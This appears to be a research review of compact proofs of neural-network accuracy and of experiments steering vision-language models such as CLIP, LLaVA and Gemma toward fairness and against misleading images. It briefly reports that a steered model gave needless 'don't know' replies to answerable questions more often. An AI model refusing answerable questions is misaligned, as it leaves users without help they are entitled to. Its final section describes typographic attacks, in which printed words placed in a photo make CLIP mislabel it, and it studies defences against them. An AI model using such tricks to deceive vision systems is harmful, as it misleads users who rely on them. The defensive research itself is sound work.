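The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantee weakens quickly as proofs get shorter still. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the shorter kind. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, but among proofs of equal length, the bound was tighter for models whose attention followed the simple size rule more closely. The quality of the explanation therefore mattered as well as the amount of computation.

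### How small errors add up

The choice of proof doesn't change a model's accuracy, so the lost percentage points come from what the explanation leaves out. Suppose that, according to the explanation, the right answer scores 5 points higher than the next best answer, and that 100 unexplained parts of the network can each change this lead by up to 0.1. If their effects are unrelated, they mostly cancel and typically add up to no more than about 1, so the model is almost always right. But a proof has to allow for all 100 reducing the lead at once, by a total of 10. Unless someone can rule this out, the proof can't guarantee that the model's answer is right.

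Bounding each part separately can also combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose two parts contribute 6 and −1 to the lead when the largest number is 40, and 1 and 4 when it is 50. The total is 5 both times, but adding the lowest value of each part gives 1 − 1 = 0. Gross and colleagues avoid some of this loss by moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before taking the minimum. Without this step, the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

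Errors grow faster when matrices are multiplied. Attention in these models depends on a product of four matrices, each of which contains a small remainder that looks like noise. In the conference slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), one measure of the combined remainder is about 1.8 when everything is multiplied out. A method that needs less computation multiplies only some of the matrices and gives a bound of 5.7. The method that needs the least bounds each matrix in turn and gives 97. That bound is so loose that the guaranteed accuracy is trivial, and a deep network has many more such multiplications.

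### Later proofs

The first network had no multilayer perceptron (MLP), the nonlinear component that does much of the computation in a typical transformer. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network with an MLP. It has roughly 200,000 parameters and adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. They found that the MLP approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under a curve. This let them bound the MLP's error for every input without running the network on each one. The bounds were 48% to 70% of the typical size of the correct value, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. A bound below 100% is somewhat informative, but these were at least ten times too loose. They also apply only to the MLP's output, not to the accuracy of the whole network.

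In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) obtained tighter results for networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates the right answer's lead in the ideal network and how far the real network's outputs can differ from the ideal ones. For any input where the lead is larger than that difference, the real network must be right. The explanation implies that the lead is the same for all 14,400 inputs, so the program only has to run the ideal network once.

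The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 trained networks, but guaranteed only 0% for about half. Many of those networks had learned a variant that the explanation doesn't cover, even though all 100 had the same design and were trained on the same task. An explanation that holds for one network may therefore fail for another trained in the same way.

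Wu and colleagues also tested an explanation that other researchers had proposed for these networks. It gave a bound of 0% every time, which does not refute it, because the proof may have been too pessimistic. Those researchers had supported the explanation with interventions, in which they changed the network's internals and observed the effect. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be true, the results still favored it. This is a warning for steering research, which relies heavily on interventions.

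Gross has since tried to extend the method to language models with crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on all of a network's layers together. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), he described the plan, which is to first treat the crosscoder's features as a perfect account of the network, then bound the error in that account and the interactions between pairs of features. If there are far fewer features than inputs, this could take less computation than running every input, though Gross said it might save none. The resulting bounds were informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the full model. Complete proofs of useful accuracy therefore exist only for small networks on artificial tasks, whereas LLaVA has billions of parameters.

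### The dispute over scaling

Gross told Filan that he had not met any fundamental obstacle to larger proofs. He did not expect proofs about large models in their present form, but thought they might be possible if developers were willing to change the models. Developers could fine-tune a model to suppress noise that has no function. They could also rearrange components that happen to interfere little with one another so that the design keeps interference low, which is easier to prove. For the highest stakes, he would rather have an AI system write a small conventional program and prove that program correct than prove anything about the AI system itself.

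He also expected AI to do much of the proof writing. Proofs about software can be 10 or 100 times as long as the program, which matters less if a machine writes them and a proof checker verifies them. AI systems now write long machine-checked proofs in both mathematics and software, so this part of his forecast has held up well. Automation makes proofs easier to find, but it can't create a short proof where none exists, or prove that errors never line up if they do on some inputs.

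The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the original work but considers provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". It argues that a proof must cover every way a network's parts could interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Showing that no hidden pattern exists is often harder than finding one. For example, the digits of π look random, but nobody has proved that each appears a tenth of the time.

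ARC proposes heuristic explanations instead. These start from the assumption that parts of a network are unrelated until someone points out a relationship, and they give an estimate of the errors rather than a bound. In the example with 100 unexplained parts, the estimate of their combined effect would be about 1, which implies that the model is nearly always right. ARC's estimate for the largest-number models came much closer to their true accuracy than the proofs did.

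An estimate of this kind is open to revision, so it is not a guarantee in the way a proof is. The difference matters most when someone is looking for failures, such as an attacker who designs an image to mislead a model. The attacker is searching for exactly the input on which the errors add together. In Gross's example from software, a proof that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks "print" also rules out attackers running any code they like, because such code could print. Evidence that unwanted printing is very rare does not rule this out.

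Neither side expects a proof about today's large networks. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) rate compact proofs highly as a way to judge explanations, but they also call scaling them to much larger models an open problem. The two sides disagree mainly about whether developers can train capable future models whose unexplained remainder is small enough to bound. The networks that Wu and colleagues could not certify show that ordinary training does not reliably produce such models, even on a small task.

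A steering vector, which covers only one direction in a representation, is a far less complete explanation than any that these proofs use.

### Using CLIP to state what a proof is about

None of these proofs involves images. Images are difficult partly because a property such as "the picture shows wheels" has no definition in terms of pixels. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) use CLIP to define such properties. They learn a map from an image classifier's representations to CLIP's embedding space, where the strength of a concept is the mapped representation's similarity to a caption describing it. A user can then write a rule such as "whenever the classifier answers 'truck', wheels are more strongly present than ears", and a solver checks whether the rule holds throughout a chosen region of representations. They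 demonstrated this on a classifier for ten everyday categories.

The proof assumes that CLIP's similarity scores track what is in the picture and that the learned map between the two models is accurate. If CLIP scores a woman in a white coat lower for "doctor" than a man in the same coat, a rule about doctors will have the same bias, and the solver will not detect it. Using such a rule to certify that CLIP itself is fair would be circular.

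### What a proof of fairness would need

In the largest-number task, the correct answer and the set of inputs each take one line to define. The same kind of theorem could in principle cover fairness. If a proof showed that a model recognises at least 95% of male doctors and at least 95% of female doctors, the gap between the two rates could not exceed 5 points. But the proof would have to be tight. A proof that guaranteed only 28% for each group could not rule out a gap as large as 72 points, even if the true gap were zero.

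The harder problem is defining "photographs of female doctors" formally. A uniform distribution over all possible pixel values does not work because nearly every image drawn from it would be visual noise. A fixed collection of labelled photographs is easy to define, but running the model on all of them already gives the exact answer, and a shorter proof would not extend the result to other photographs. An image generator also defines a distribution, but a proof based on it would cover generated pictures and would depend on how the generator depicts doctors.

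Gross suggested to Filan that a proof could begin with a rough stand-in for the property, such as whether a second model classifies an output as safe, over a very broad set of inputs. He doesn't claim that this defines safety, but he hopes a short enough proof would reveal which parts of the model produce the behaviour, so that people could judge whether those parts do what they want. For the blind user looking for a doctor, such a theorem would guarantee only that the second model classifies the assistant's answers as safe, and the second model may share the assistant's stereotypes.

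## Experiments on steering vision-language models towards fairness

No proof covers the text a vision-language model generates about photographs of people, so the claim that steering makes these models fairer rests on experiments. Researchers have tried learning changes to individual neurons, applying a formula to CLIP's embeddings, switching off features of a sparse autoencoder, and deleting a direction from every layer of a language model. Each study reports a lower score on some measure of bias. A lower score can mean that the model treats groups more equally or that it has become less able to tell people apart.

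### A learned change to each neuron

Direct Steering Optimization (DSO), the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, changes the activations h of a layer to

h' = h + λ(a ⊙ h + b)

where a and b hold one number for each neuron and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every input, which corresponds to b alone. The extra term rescales each neuron in proportion to its current value. If a neuron has a = −0.5 and b = 0.1, then with λ = 1 an activation of 2 becomes 2 − 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. The user can turn λ up or down between 0 and 1 without fitting anything again. The researchers apply the change to the normalisation layers of the language model, which rescale activations between its main components.

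DSO uses reinforcement learning to adjust a and b to increase a reward. Each training example shows a man and a woman with the same occupation, and the model has to pick which one is, for example, the doctor. The reward penalises whichever answer the model currently favours, so if training overshoots and the model picks the woman as the doctor more than half the time, picking the man earns +1. A small penalty on a and b discourages changes to neurons that matter little. Changing only 60% of the neurons in these layers worked almost as well as changing all of them.

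The theorem about this reward covers only the dataset used for training. A second theorem concerns the model's other abilities. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the steered model's distribution of answers has moved from the original one:

change in average score ≤ σ √(2 × KL divergence)

Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so σ is 1/2. A divergence of 0.02 then limits the change in accuracy to 10 percentage points, but at a divergence of 2 the limit is 100 points, the largest change possible.

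The stated objective includes a cap on this divergence, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not enforce it in training, because bias kept falling as the divergence grew. The divergence reaches 64 in one of their plots, for Google's Gemma 3 4B. They rely on λ to keep it small afterwards. They also measured the divergence on questions about occupations, whereas bounding the loss on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, would require the divergence on MMMU's own questions. The theorem is correct, but it does not certify the steered models in the experiments.

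### How an average can hide bias

The experiments cover five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The images come from SocialCounterfactuals and GenderBias-VL, two datasets with matched pictures of men and women in the same occupations. The researchers asked each model either to identify the person with a given occupation or to choose whom to hire for it. DSO needs only 600 examples for fitting.

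Their main measure, per-occupation bias, is the average absolute stereotype gap, whereas the overall stereotype gap keeps the signs. Two occupations are enough to show how the measures can move in opposite directions:

| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Model picks the man as doctor | 65% | 30% |
| Stereotype gap for doctors | +30 | −40 |
| Model picks the woman as nurse | 55% | 70% |
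| Stereotype gap for nurses | +10 | +40 |
| Overall stereotype gap | 20 | 0 |
| Per-occupation bias | 20 | 40 |

The steered model in this example chooses women 70% of the time for both jobs. The overall gap is zero because this bias goes against the stereotype for doctors and matches it for nurses, so the two effects cancel.

On the hiring task, steering Gemma 3 4B with a fixed vector (a difference between averages) cut the overall gap from 13.5 points to 0.1 but raised per-occupation bias from 28.8 to 43.0. Judged by the overall gap alone, this would look like a near-perfect success. Gemma 3 12B had an overall gap of only 0.8 points before steering, but its per-occupation bias was 36.7, and fixed-vector steering raised it to 65.4.

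DSO can produce the opposite pattern. It lowered Gemma 3 12B's hiring bias from 36.7 to 19.8 points while the overall gap grew from 0.8 to 13.5. The model's preferences weakened, but the remaining ones followed stereotypes more consistently.

Fixed vectors sometimes reduced bias. On the same task, they lowered Llama 3.2 11B's bias from 19.7 to 12.2 points. Instructing the model not to discriminate was just as unpredictable. It reduced Llama's hiring bias on GenderBias-VL from 14.8 to 8.4 points, compared with 12.4 for DSO, but on SocialCounterfactuals it raised the same model's bias in identifying occupations from 30.2 to 39.2 points. DSO was the only method that reduced per-occupation bias at full strength for every model, task and dataset in the main experiments.

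### Fairer choices or more guessing

The order of the two people in each test is random, so a model that always answered "Candidate A" would have no measurable gender bias but would be useless. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore also test accuracy on pairs in which only one person has the occupation, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

The two figures are more informative together. Suppose someone replaced a fixed share of the unsteered model's answers with coin flips. Its bias and its advantage over 50% accuracy would shrink by the same proportion. This gives a baseline for what guessing alone would achieve at the accuracy that remains after DSO. The last column below is a calculation from the published figures for identifying occupations at full strength:

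| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Per-occupation bias | Bias if coin flips caused the loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, SocialCounterfactuals | 95.4% → 95.4% | 26.5 → 15.0 | 26.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, SocialCounterfactuals | 95.7% → 94.0% | 32.7 → 15.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SocialCounterfactuals | 96.5% → 80.0% | 25.8 → 8.7 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, SocialCounterfactuals | 94.8% → 88.0% | 30.2 → 23.4 | 25.6 |
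| Qwen 2.5 7B, GenderBias-VL | 97.0% → 94.9% | 28.0 → 14.0 | 26.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B, GenderBias-VL | 92.0% → 69.0% | 33.9 → 17.5 | 15.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B, GenderBias-VL | 96.8% → 72.5% | 35.0 → 19.6 | 16.8 |

In the first two rows, DSO roughly halved the bias with almost no loss of accuracy on this task, which guessing cannot explain, though Qwen 2.5 3B lost 5 points on MMMU. In the last two rows, DSO did no better than coin flips would have. Gemma 3 12B appears at both ends of the table, because DSO barely lowered its accuracy on one dataset but lowered it sharply on the other.

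Lower values of λ avoid most of the damage. With λ = 0.2, Qwen 2.5 7B had a bias of 15.4 points on SocialCounterfactuals and kept an accuracy of 95.7%. On GenderBias-VL, however, the same setting only reduced Gemma 3 4B's bias from 33.9 to 30.5 points.

Sampling error also keeps this measure above zero, because the measure uses the absolute value of each gap. In 100 fair coin flips, the shares of heads and tails differ by about 8 points on average. The published standard errors suggest about 100 pairs per occupation, so a score of 8.7 may be close to what an unbiased model would get.

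It is less clear whether balanced choices help the blind user. In the pairs that measure bias, both people are doctors, and the most useful answer is that both are. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note in their supplement that the models gave this answer in under 1% of cases, and in under 5% when the prompt explicitly invited it. They treat naming one person and naming both as valid, and aim only to balance which person the model picks when it names one. A user who relied on the balanced assistant would still usually hear about only one of the two doctors.

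In tests of text-only language models, one drawback of steering was that models refused to answer more often. DSO cut one small Qwen model's bias from 60.4 to 5.9 points on a task that involved working out whom a pronoun referred to, but the share of "don't know" replies to questions with a clear answer rose from 13.6% to 45.6%.

The only evidence of transfer is that the reduction in bias persisted across four rewordings of the prompt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran DSO on both image datasets but report no test that fitted a and b on one and measured bias on the other. They also extended the method to race and found that it reduced differences between white and Black workers in two models, again on SocialCounterfactuals.

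### Equal similarity to group prompts

Lian and colleagues edit CLIP's embeddings without using images for fitting, so fitting and testing on the same dataset is less of a concern for their method. A language model writes several versions of each group prompt, such as "a photo of a masculine doctor", and the method averages their embeddings. An edited embedding is equally similar to the male and female prompts exactly when it has no component along the difference between those prompts' embeddings. The edit could remove that component completely, but the researchers compromise between fairness and preserving the embedding. Their theorem bounds how much utility is lost in either case.

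Suppose the attribute component has length 0.3 in both an image embedding and a caption embedding, and the edit removes it completely. The remaining part of each has length √(1 − 0.3²) = 0.954, and the edit then stretches it back to length 1. Each new embedding has a similarity of 0.954 to the old one, which puts them √(2 × (1 − 0.954)) ≈ 0.30 apart. The theorem adds the distances for image and caption:

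change in image-text similarity ≤ 0.30 + 0.30 ≈ 0.61 (before rounding each term).

For comparison, images generated from explicit prompts in the same study had an average CLIP score of 32.8, or a similarity of about 0.33. Under the theorem, an edit could move such a similarity anywhere from −0.28 to 0.94, so it could destroy the match between image and caption.

For full removal, the change can be calculated exactly. Let c be the similarity after the edit, and s the cosine between the two attribute components. The similarity before the edit was 0.91c + 0.09s, so the change is

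c − (0.91c + 0.09s) = 0.09(c − s).

Since c and s both lie between −1 and 1, the change cannot exceed 0.18. If the similarity starts at 0.33, it cannot change by more than about 0.13. The published bound is much looser because it does not account for the edit removing the same direction from both embeddings.

The compromise that Lian and colleagues use shrinks the component from 0.3 to about 0.12 and has a bound of about 0.38. Some of the component remains, so the edited embedding is not equally similar to the two group prompts, and the method meets its own definition of fairness only approximately.

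The measured losses were mostly far smaller than these bounds:

| Task | Bias | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in CelebA faces | Average gap in recognition rates: 25.1 → 23.6 | F1 score: 54.0 → 56.5 |
| 18 occupations in FACET photographs | Average gap in recognition rates: 8.9 → 8.3 | F1 score: 70.8 → 70.7 |
| Image search in COCO | Skew: 13.4 → 10.1 | Right image in top five: 83.8% → 81.1% |
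| Image search in Flickr30K | Skew: 20.3 → 11.8 | Right image in top five: 91.0% → 90.4% |
| Image generation | Imbalance: 47.9 → 39.7 | Right gender when the prompt states it: 75.4% → 74.6% |

The F1 score combines the share of a class's members that the model finds with the share of its labels that are right. The last figure for image generation comes from five difficult prompts that people checked by hand. The average CLIP score across all prompts that stated a gender fell much more, from 32.8 to 24.2. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee concerns geometry and does not directly cover F1 scores or search results.

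The drop in imbalance from 47.9 to 39.7 corresponds to a change in the split between men and women from 84/16 to 78/22. For the five most unbalanced occupations, the typical split improved from about 91/9 to about 70/30.

Skew is the logarithm of the ratio between the most over-represented group's share of the search results and its share of the whole collection, averaged over searches and multiplied by 100. In Flickr30K, the fall from 20.3 to 11.8 means this over-representation dropped from about 22% to 13%. The COCO test is much less sensitive because it examines the top 1,000 results from a collection of only 1,368 image-caption pairs. Any method therefore returns nearly three quarters of the collection, and the skew cannot exceed 31 however biased the ranking is. A user who looks at the first ten images could see much more bias than this test can detect.

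### Eight methods on the same photographs

Lian and colleagues also ran seven earlier methods on the same CLIP model, which makes the results easier to compare than when each paper chooses its own test. On CelebA, the average gap between groups was 25.1 points without debiasing. RoboShot reduced it the most, to 23.3, and two other methods made it slightly worse.

On FACET, the average gender gap in how often CLIP recognised people's occupations was 8.9 points before editing and between 8.1 and 9.3 afterwards, depending on which of the eight methods was used. The largest gap for any occupation was 49.8 points before editing and between 47.3 and 50.4 afterwards.

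The comparison also tests methods on data unlike the data they were fitted to. SFID and FairerCLIP learn from face datasets with labels for attributes such as gender. They reduced the average gap by about one point on CelebA, which also consists of faces. On FACET, which shows whole people in varied scenes, the gap rose from 8.9 to 9.3 with SFID and 9.2 with FairerCLIP. Lian and colleagues attribute this to the narrow training data. They may be right, but two methods that edit only text embeddings and use no labelled images did no better on FACET.

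One older method shows why the choice of direction matters. It removes everything in an embedding that lies along the group prompts, including the part that means "doctor". It balanced generated images as well as the new method did, but when a prompt stated a gender, the generator followed it in only 53.4% of the difficult cases, compared with 74.6% for the new method.

### Switching off features for gender

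In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) look for individual features that represent a social group. They train a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of CLIP's image or text encoder. For each group, such as women, they then find the features that are active in at least 90% of that group's examples but in less than 90% of every other group's. They set the one with the highest average activation to zero. Finding these features requires group labels, although training the autoencoder does not.

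The autoencoder then rebuilds the embedding without the selected features. Because this reconstruction is imperfect, An and colleagues mix it with the original:

new embedding = α × reconstruction + (1 − α) × original

They varied α and measured gender skew in searches of FairFace, a dataset of faces, along with accuracy at recognising ten easy classes of object:

| α | Skew, image encoder edited | Object accuracy | Skew, text encoder edited | Object accuracy |
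|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8 | 99.5% | 16.7 | 99.1% |
| 0.2 | 17.8 | 99.3% | 12.8 | 99.0% |
| 0.4 | 16.2 | 99.0% | 8.7 | 99.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.2 | 98.5% | 7.4 | 98.9% |
| 0.6 | 14.2 | 97.5% | 7.1 | 98.5% |
| 0.8 | 11.7 | 88.6% | 9.2 | 96.3% |
| 1.0 | 10.6 | 59.1% | 13.2 | 87.8% |

With the text encoder, skew falls until α reaches 0.6 and then almost doubles. Skew does not show which gender the results favour, so the edit may have pushed them past balance and towards the other gender. It may also have damaged the text embeddings, and the published averages do not separate the two effects. Either way, a stronger edit is not always fairer, and the best value of α could differ on another dataset.

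With the image encoder, skew keeps falling, but at full strength the model misidentifies four in ten easy objects. This again raises the question of whether the edit removes bias or information in general. An and colleagues ran a useful control, in which they switched off random features instead:

| Skew for the targeted attribute, image encoder | Random features off | Features for that attribute off |
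|---|---|---|
| Gender, α = 0.6 | 14.1 | 13.9 |
| Gender, α = 1.0 | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| Age, α = 0.6 | 95.8 | 83.2 |
| Age, α = 1.0 | 90.1 | 72.7 |
| Race, α = 0.6 | 61.0 | 55.8 |
| Race, α = 1.0 | 57.6 | 43.5 |

The selected features clearly matter for age and race but make almost no difference for gender. Nearly all of the reduction in gender skew from 18.8 to 13.9 comes from passing the embedding through the autoencoder, whichever features are switched off. At full strength, switching off the age features reduced gender skew to 9.2, a larger reduction than switching off the gender features produced. The researchers link this to uneven numbers of men and women in the age groups and to age features that respond mostly to one gender. These results do not support the explanation that the features chosen for gender carry the image encoder's gender bias. The researchers found better evidence of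 specificity in the text encoder, where switching off the gender features reduced gender bias and left age bias almost unchanged.

The baselines are also uncertain. At α = 0 the edit does nothing, so both skew columns should start at the same number, but they start at 18.8 and 16.7. A separate comparison gives 21.9 for unedited CLIP on what appear to be the same searches. Different image samples might explain this. The discrepancy is too small to cast doubt on the fall to 7.1 with the text encoder, but it is as large as several of the smaller effects.

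Results also varied with the model. Editing the text encoder worked better than editing the image encoder in the smaller of two CLIP models, but worse in the larger one, where it raised the skew for prompts about activities from 23.2 to 26.9. Editing both usually gave a result between the two. Lian and colleagues, however, found that their method worked best when they edited both. Neither finding seems safe to apply to a new model without testing it there first.

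### From search results to answers

An and colleagues also applied the method to models that answer in sentences. In LLaVA-1.5, the probability of a "yes" differed significantly between pictures of men and women for 62% of questions about skills, occupations and character. Steering at strength α = 0.6 reduced this share to 50%, with no loss on a general test of perception and reasoning. Steering at full strength reduced it to 41% but lowered the general score by a fifth. In InternVL2, the method reduced the share by 40% to 50%.

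On a second benchmark, SBBench, the picture does not contain enough information to answer the question, so the correct response is "cannot be determined". The edit raised InternVL2's score on gender questions from 83.8% to 86.7%. A model that always declined to answer would score 100%, so this benchmark needs a companion test with answerable questions about the same kinds of people.

An and colleagues used SBBench to study how the choice of fitting data affects the result. They trained some autoencoders on FairFace and others on edited versions of SBBench's own images. The FairFace autoencoders did better on SBBench, by about 2 points on gender questions. The researchers suggest this may be because the edited sets contained only a few hundred images each. Among the FairFace autoencoders, selecting the gender features with FairFace as well gave 86.7%, compared with 86.3% for selecting them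 with the edited SBBench images. The researchers describe this as an advantage of in-distribution data, meaning data similar to the autoencoder's training data. The advantage is small, and it reversed for age questions under a second scoring method.

The most relevant test for a guarantee uses two datasets, PATA and PAIRS, that do not overlap with FairFace. Average gender skew across both datasets and four kinds of prompt fell from 18.2 to 12.1. Skew fell for seven of the eight combinations of dataset and prompt type, but rose from 10.2 to 11.9 for prompts about activities on PATA. The method therefore reduces skew on new images on average, at least for gender and image search, but this does not guarantee a reduction in each use.

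### Leaving attributes unmentioned

A model can also treat people differently in open-ended descriptions, for example by commenting on race when the prompt doesn't ask about it. In *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time*, Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues (2024) try to stop LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision from mentioning race, gender, age or body type unnecessarily.

One version of the method computes a steering vector by subtracting the average activations for ordinary inputs from those for inputs that provoke comments about a given attribute. The other needs no dataset. It moves the current image's visual tokens one small step in the direction that should make words about the attribute more likely, and uses the resulting change in activations at one layer as the steering vector. Both versions then project this vector's direction out of every layer of the language model while it writes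 its answer.

Ratzlaff and colleagues generated about 1.8 million responses to prompts such as a request for five keywords about a person. They counted mentions of each attribute using hand-checked lists of word pairs and, separately, GPT-4o as a judge. They report that both versions of their steering method reduced mentions of protected attributes and made the tone of the descriptions more equal between groups, while accuracy on other tasks stayed about the same.

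Asking the model to correct itself often backfired. Prompting LLaVA to rewrite its answer without bias increased references to race on SocialCounterfactuals from 790 to 1,405. When the model was first asked to explain any bias in its answer, references rose to 2,627. On a set of everyday photographs, however, the request to rewrite reduced references to gender from 617 to 275.

This study does test steering on data that differs from the data used to fit it. The researchers built steering directions from synthetic images, including some from SocialCounterfactuals, and also evaluated them on two sets of real photographs, FACET and a version of COCO labeled for skin tone and gender. The version of the method that uses only the current image is not fitted to a dataset, so this difference does not arise.

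The experiments are limited by what they measure. A model that never mentions gender can still use it to decide who the doctor is, and counting mentions would not detect this. Removing one direction does not show that the model has lost the information, just as linear erasure leaves nonlinear traces of an attribute. The tone of a description is a more direct sign of unequal treatment, but Ratzlaff and colleagues score it with a dictionary of positive and negative words. Two equally positive descriptions could still assign different jobs or abilities to the people they describe. A blind user may also sometimes want to know a person's apparent age or gender, so fewer mentions are an improvement only when the information is irrelevant.

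### Preserved accuracy says little about fairness

These studies often support a debiasing method by showing that the model still performs well on general benchmarks. Such results indicate how much general performance the method sacrifices, but not whether the model is fair on those benchmarks, because overall accuracy does not measure how errors are distributed across groups. On equal numbers of male and female doctors, a model that recognises 90% of each group has the same accuracy as one that recognises all the men and 80% of the women. An edit could turn the first model into the second without changing the benchmark score.

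The problem is worse for small groups. If a group makes up a share q of the images and overall accuracy is A, the model's error rate for that group can be as high as (1 − A)/q, capped at 100%. A model with 95% accuracy could fail on every member of a group that makes up 5% of the images. Adding more benchmarks does not help if none of them reports results by group. An and colleagues' object test covers ten classes of object and does not compare groups of people, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues do not break down their MMMU scores by group.

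## Experiments on steering vision-language models against misleading images

CLIP learned from captioned images to recognise objects and to respond to written words, and these two abilities can conflict. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) show that CLIP labels a photograph of a cat with the word "Goose" on it as a goose. Researchers call this a typographic attack. A sticky note with the wrong job title could mislead the blind user's assistant in the same way. Such a note changes an image far more than norm-based certificates allow, so the evidence on steering against these attacks comes from experiments, as it does for fairness steering.

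These experiments can show where a model represents a concept, that changing the concept changes the model's answers, or that the answers stay correct when images change in ways nobody prepared for. The blind user needs the last of these. Locating the concept of written text does not provide it, and neither does an edit that only changes some answers.

### Switching off features for written text

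Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on the image encoder of a small CLIP model. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of 49,152 features for a representation of 768 numbers. To measure how many of these features can steer the model, they first forced one feature at a time to a very high activation and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their steerability score is the sum of the squared changes. It is close to 1 if the feature moves all the probability onto one word, and about 1/n if it spreads the probability evenly over n words.

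About 11% of the 12,000 features sampled from the last layer (1,322) scored above 0.10. Roughly 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single concept, such as "dragon". The sampled features could promote about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with 50 for a sample of ordinary neurons, although there were 64 times as many features as neurons to choose from. These figures show that changing a feature can change the output, but they don't measure whether the new output is right. Joseph and colleagues also note that such high activations may push the model far outside its normal range.

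To defend against typographic attacks, they took photographs of 100 kinds of object from ImageNet and made copies with misleading words added. They selected every feature that was clearly more active on the copies, added features with similar directions, and set all 495 of them to zero. They then tested the edited model on three other collections of images with misleading text. The table also shows Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that inserts a learned token before the class name in each caption:

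| Test set | No defence | Features off | Defense-Prefix | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 66% | 72% | 73% | 73% |
| PAINT | 63% | 67% | 66% | 67% |
| Disentangling | 54% | 79% | 83% | 88% |

The edit lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 0.7 percentage points. The researchers had selected the features using computer-generated text, while PAINT and Disentangling contain real sticky notes, so the benefit carried over to somewhat different images. The size of that benefit is less certain because PAINT has only 110 images. The gain there is about four photographs, and the lead over Defense-Prefix is about one.

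Joseph and colleagues used the same procedure against spurious correlations, where a model relies on something that merely tends to accompany the right answer. In CelebA, the task was to classify gender and the misleading cue was blond hair. In Waterbirds, the task was to distinguish water birds from land birds, and the misleading cue was a background of water or land. The table shows the best result for the worst group, meaning the combination of label and cue on which CLIP was least accurate:

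| | Worst group | All images |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.8% → 81.1% | 92.8% → 93.6% |
| Waterbirds | 22.4% → 24.6% | 68.8% → 69.0% |

Switching off random features barely changed the worst group's accuracy, so the selected features did influence the answers. But the published percentages for CelebA fit a worst group of 180 photographs, which would make the gain six photographs. The Waterbirds model still got three quarters of its worst group wrong on a question with two possible answers. A different autoencoder at the same layer raised overall accuracy to 72.0% but lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.7%. The main results table combines the better figure from each autoencoder in one row, although no single autoencoder achieved both.

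When the researchers allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%, accuracy in the worst group reached 86.7% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds. Because these are the best results from twelve layers and several autoencoders, they are likely to overstate how well the method would work on new data.

### Blocking the attention heads that respond to text

Liu and colleagues looked for the parts of the image encoder that carry written text into the embedding. An attention head in the encoder collects information from the patches of an image, and some of that information goes to the class token, an extra vector whose final state becomes the image's embedding.

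Liu and colleagues trained a sparse dictionary in which every feature belongs to one head, then scored the heads in two ways. A feature's clarity score is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the images that activate it most. A feature that responds to Siamese cats scores high because photographs of them look alike, while one that responds to product labels, posters and watermarks scores low because these may share only lettering. The researchers selected heads whose average clarity was more than one standard deviation below the mean for their layer. For the second score, text attribution, they added a strip of printed words along one edge of each image and calculated how much a head's features depended on that strip.

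In the selected heads, they changed how much attention the class token pays to itself, a₀, and to each patch, aᵢ:

a₀' = α and aᵢ' = aᵢ (1 − α) / (sum of the attention to all patches)

Suppose a head gives the class token a weight of 0.2 and two patches weights of 0.5 and 0.3. With α = 0.6, the weights become 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. The researchers used α = 1, which reduces every patch's weight to zero, so the head no longer passes anything from the image to the class token.

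They tested five CLIP models of different sizes on the three collections above and on a fourth, for which an image generator had added signs, speech balloons and other lettering to ImageNet photographs. Average accuracy was:

| | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
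| Heads chosen by clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

The largest gain was 46.9 points, on Disentangling with ViT-H/14, where accuracy rose from 39.4% to 86.2%. The smallest was 4.5 points, on PAINT with ViT-L/14, with a 95% interval from −4.5 to 13.6. When the researchers chose heads by clarity, 19 of the 20 combinations of model and test set showed a statistically significant gain.

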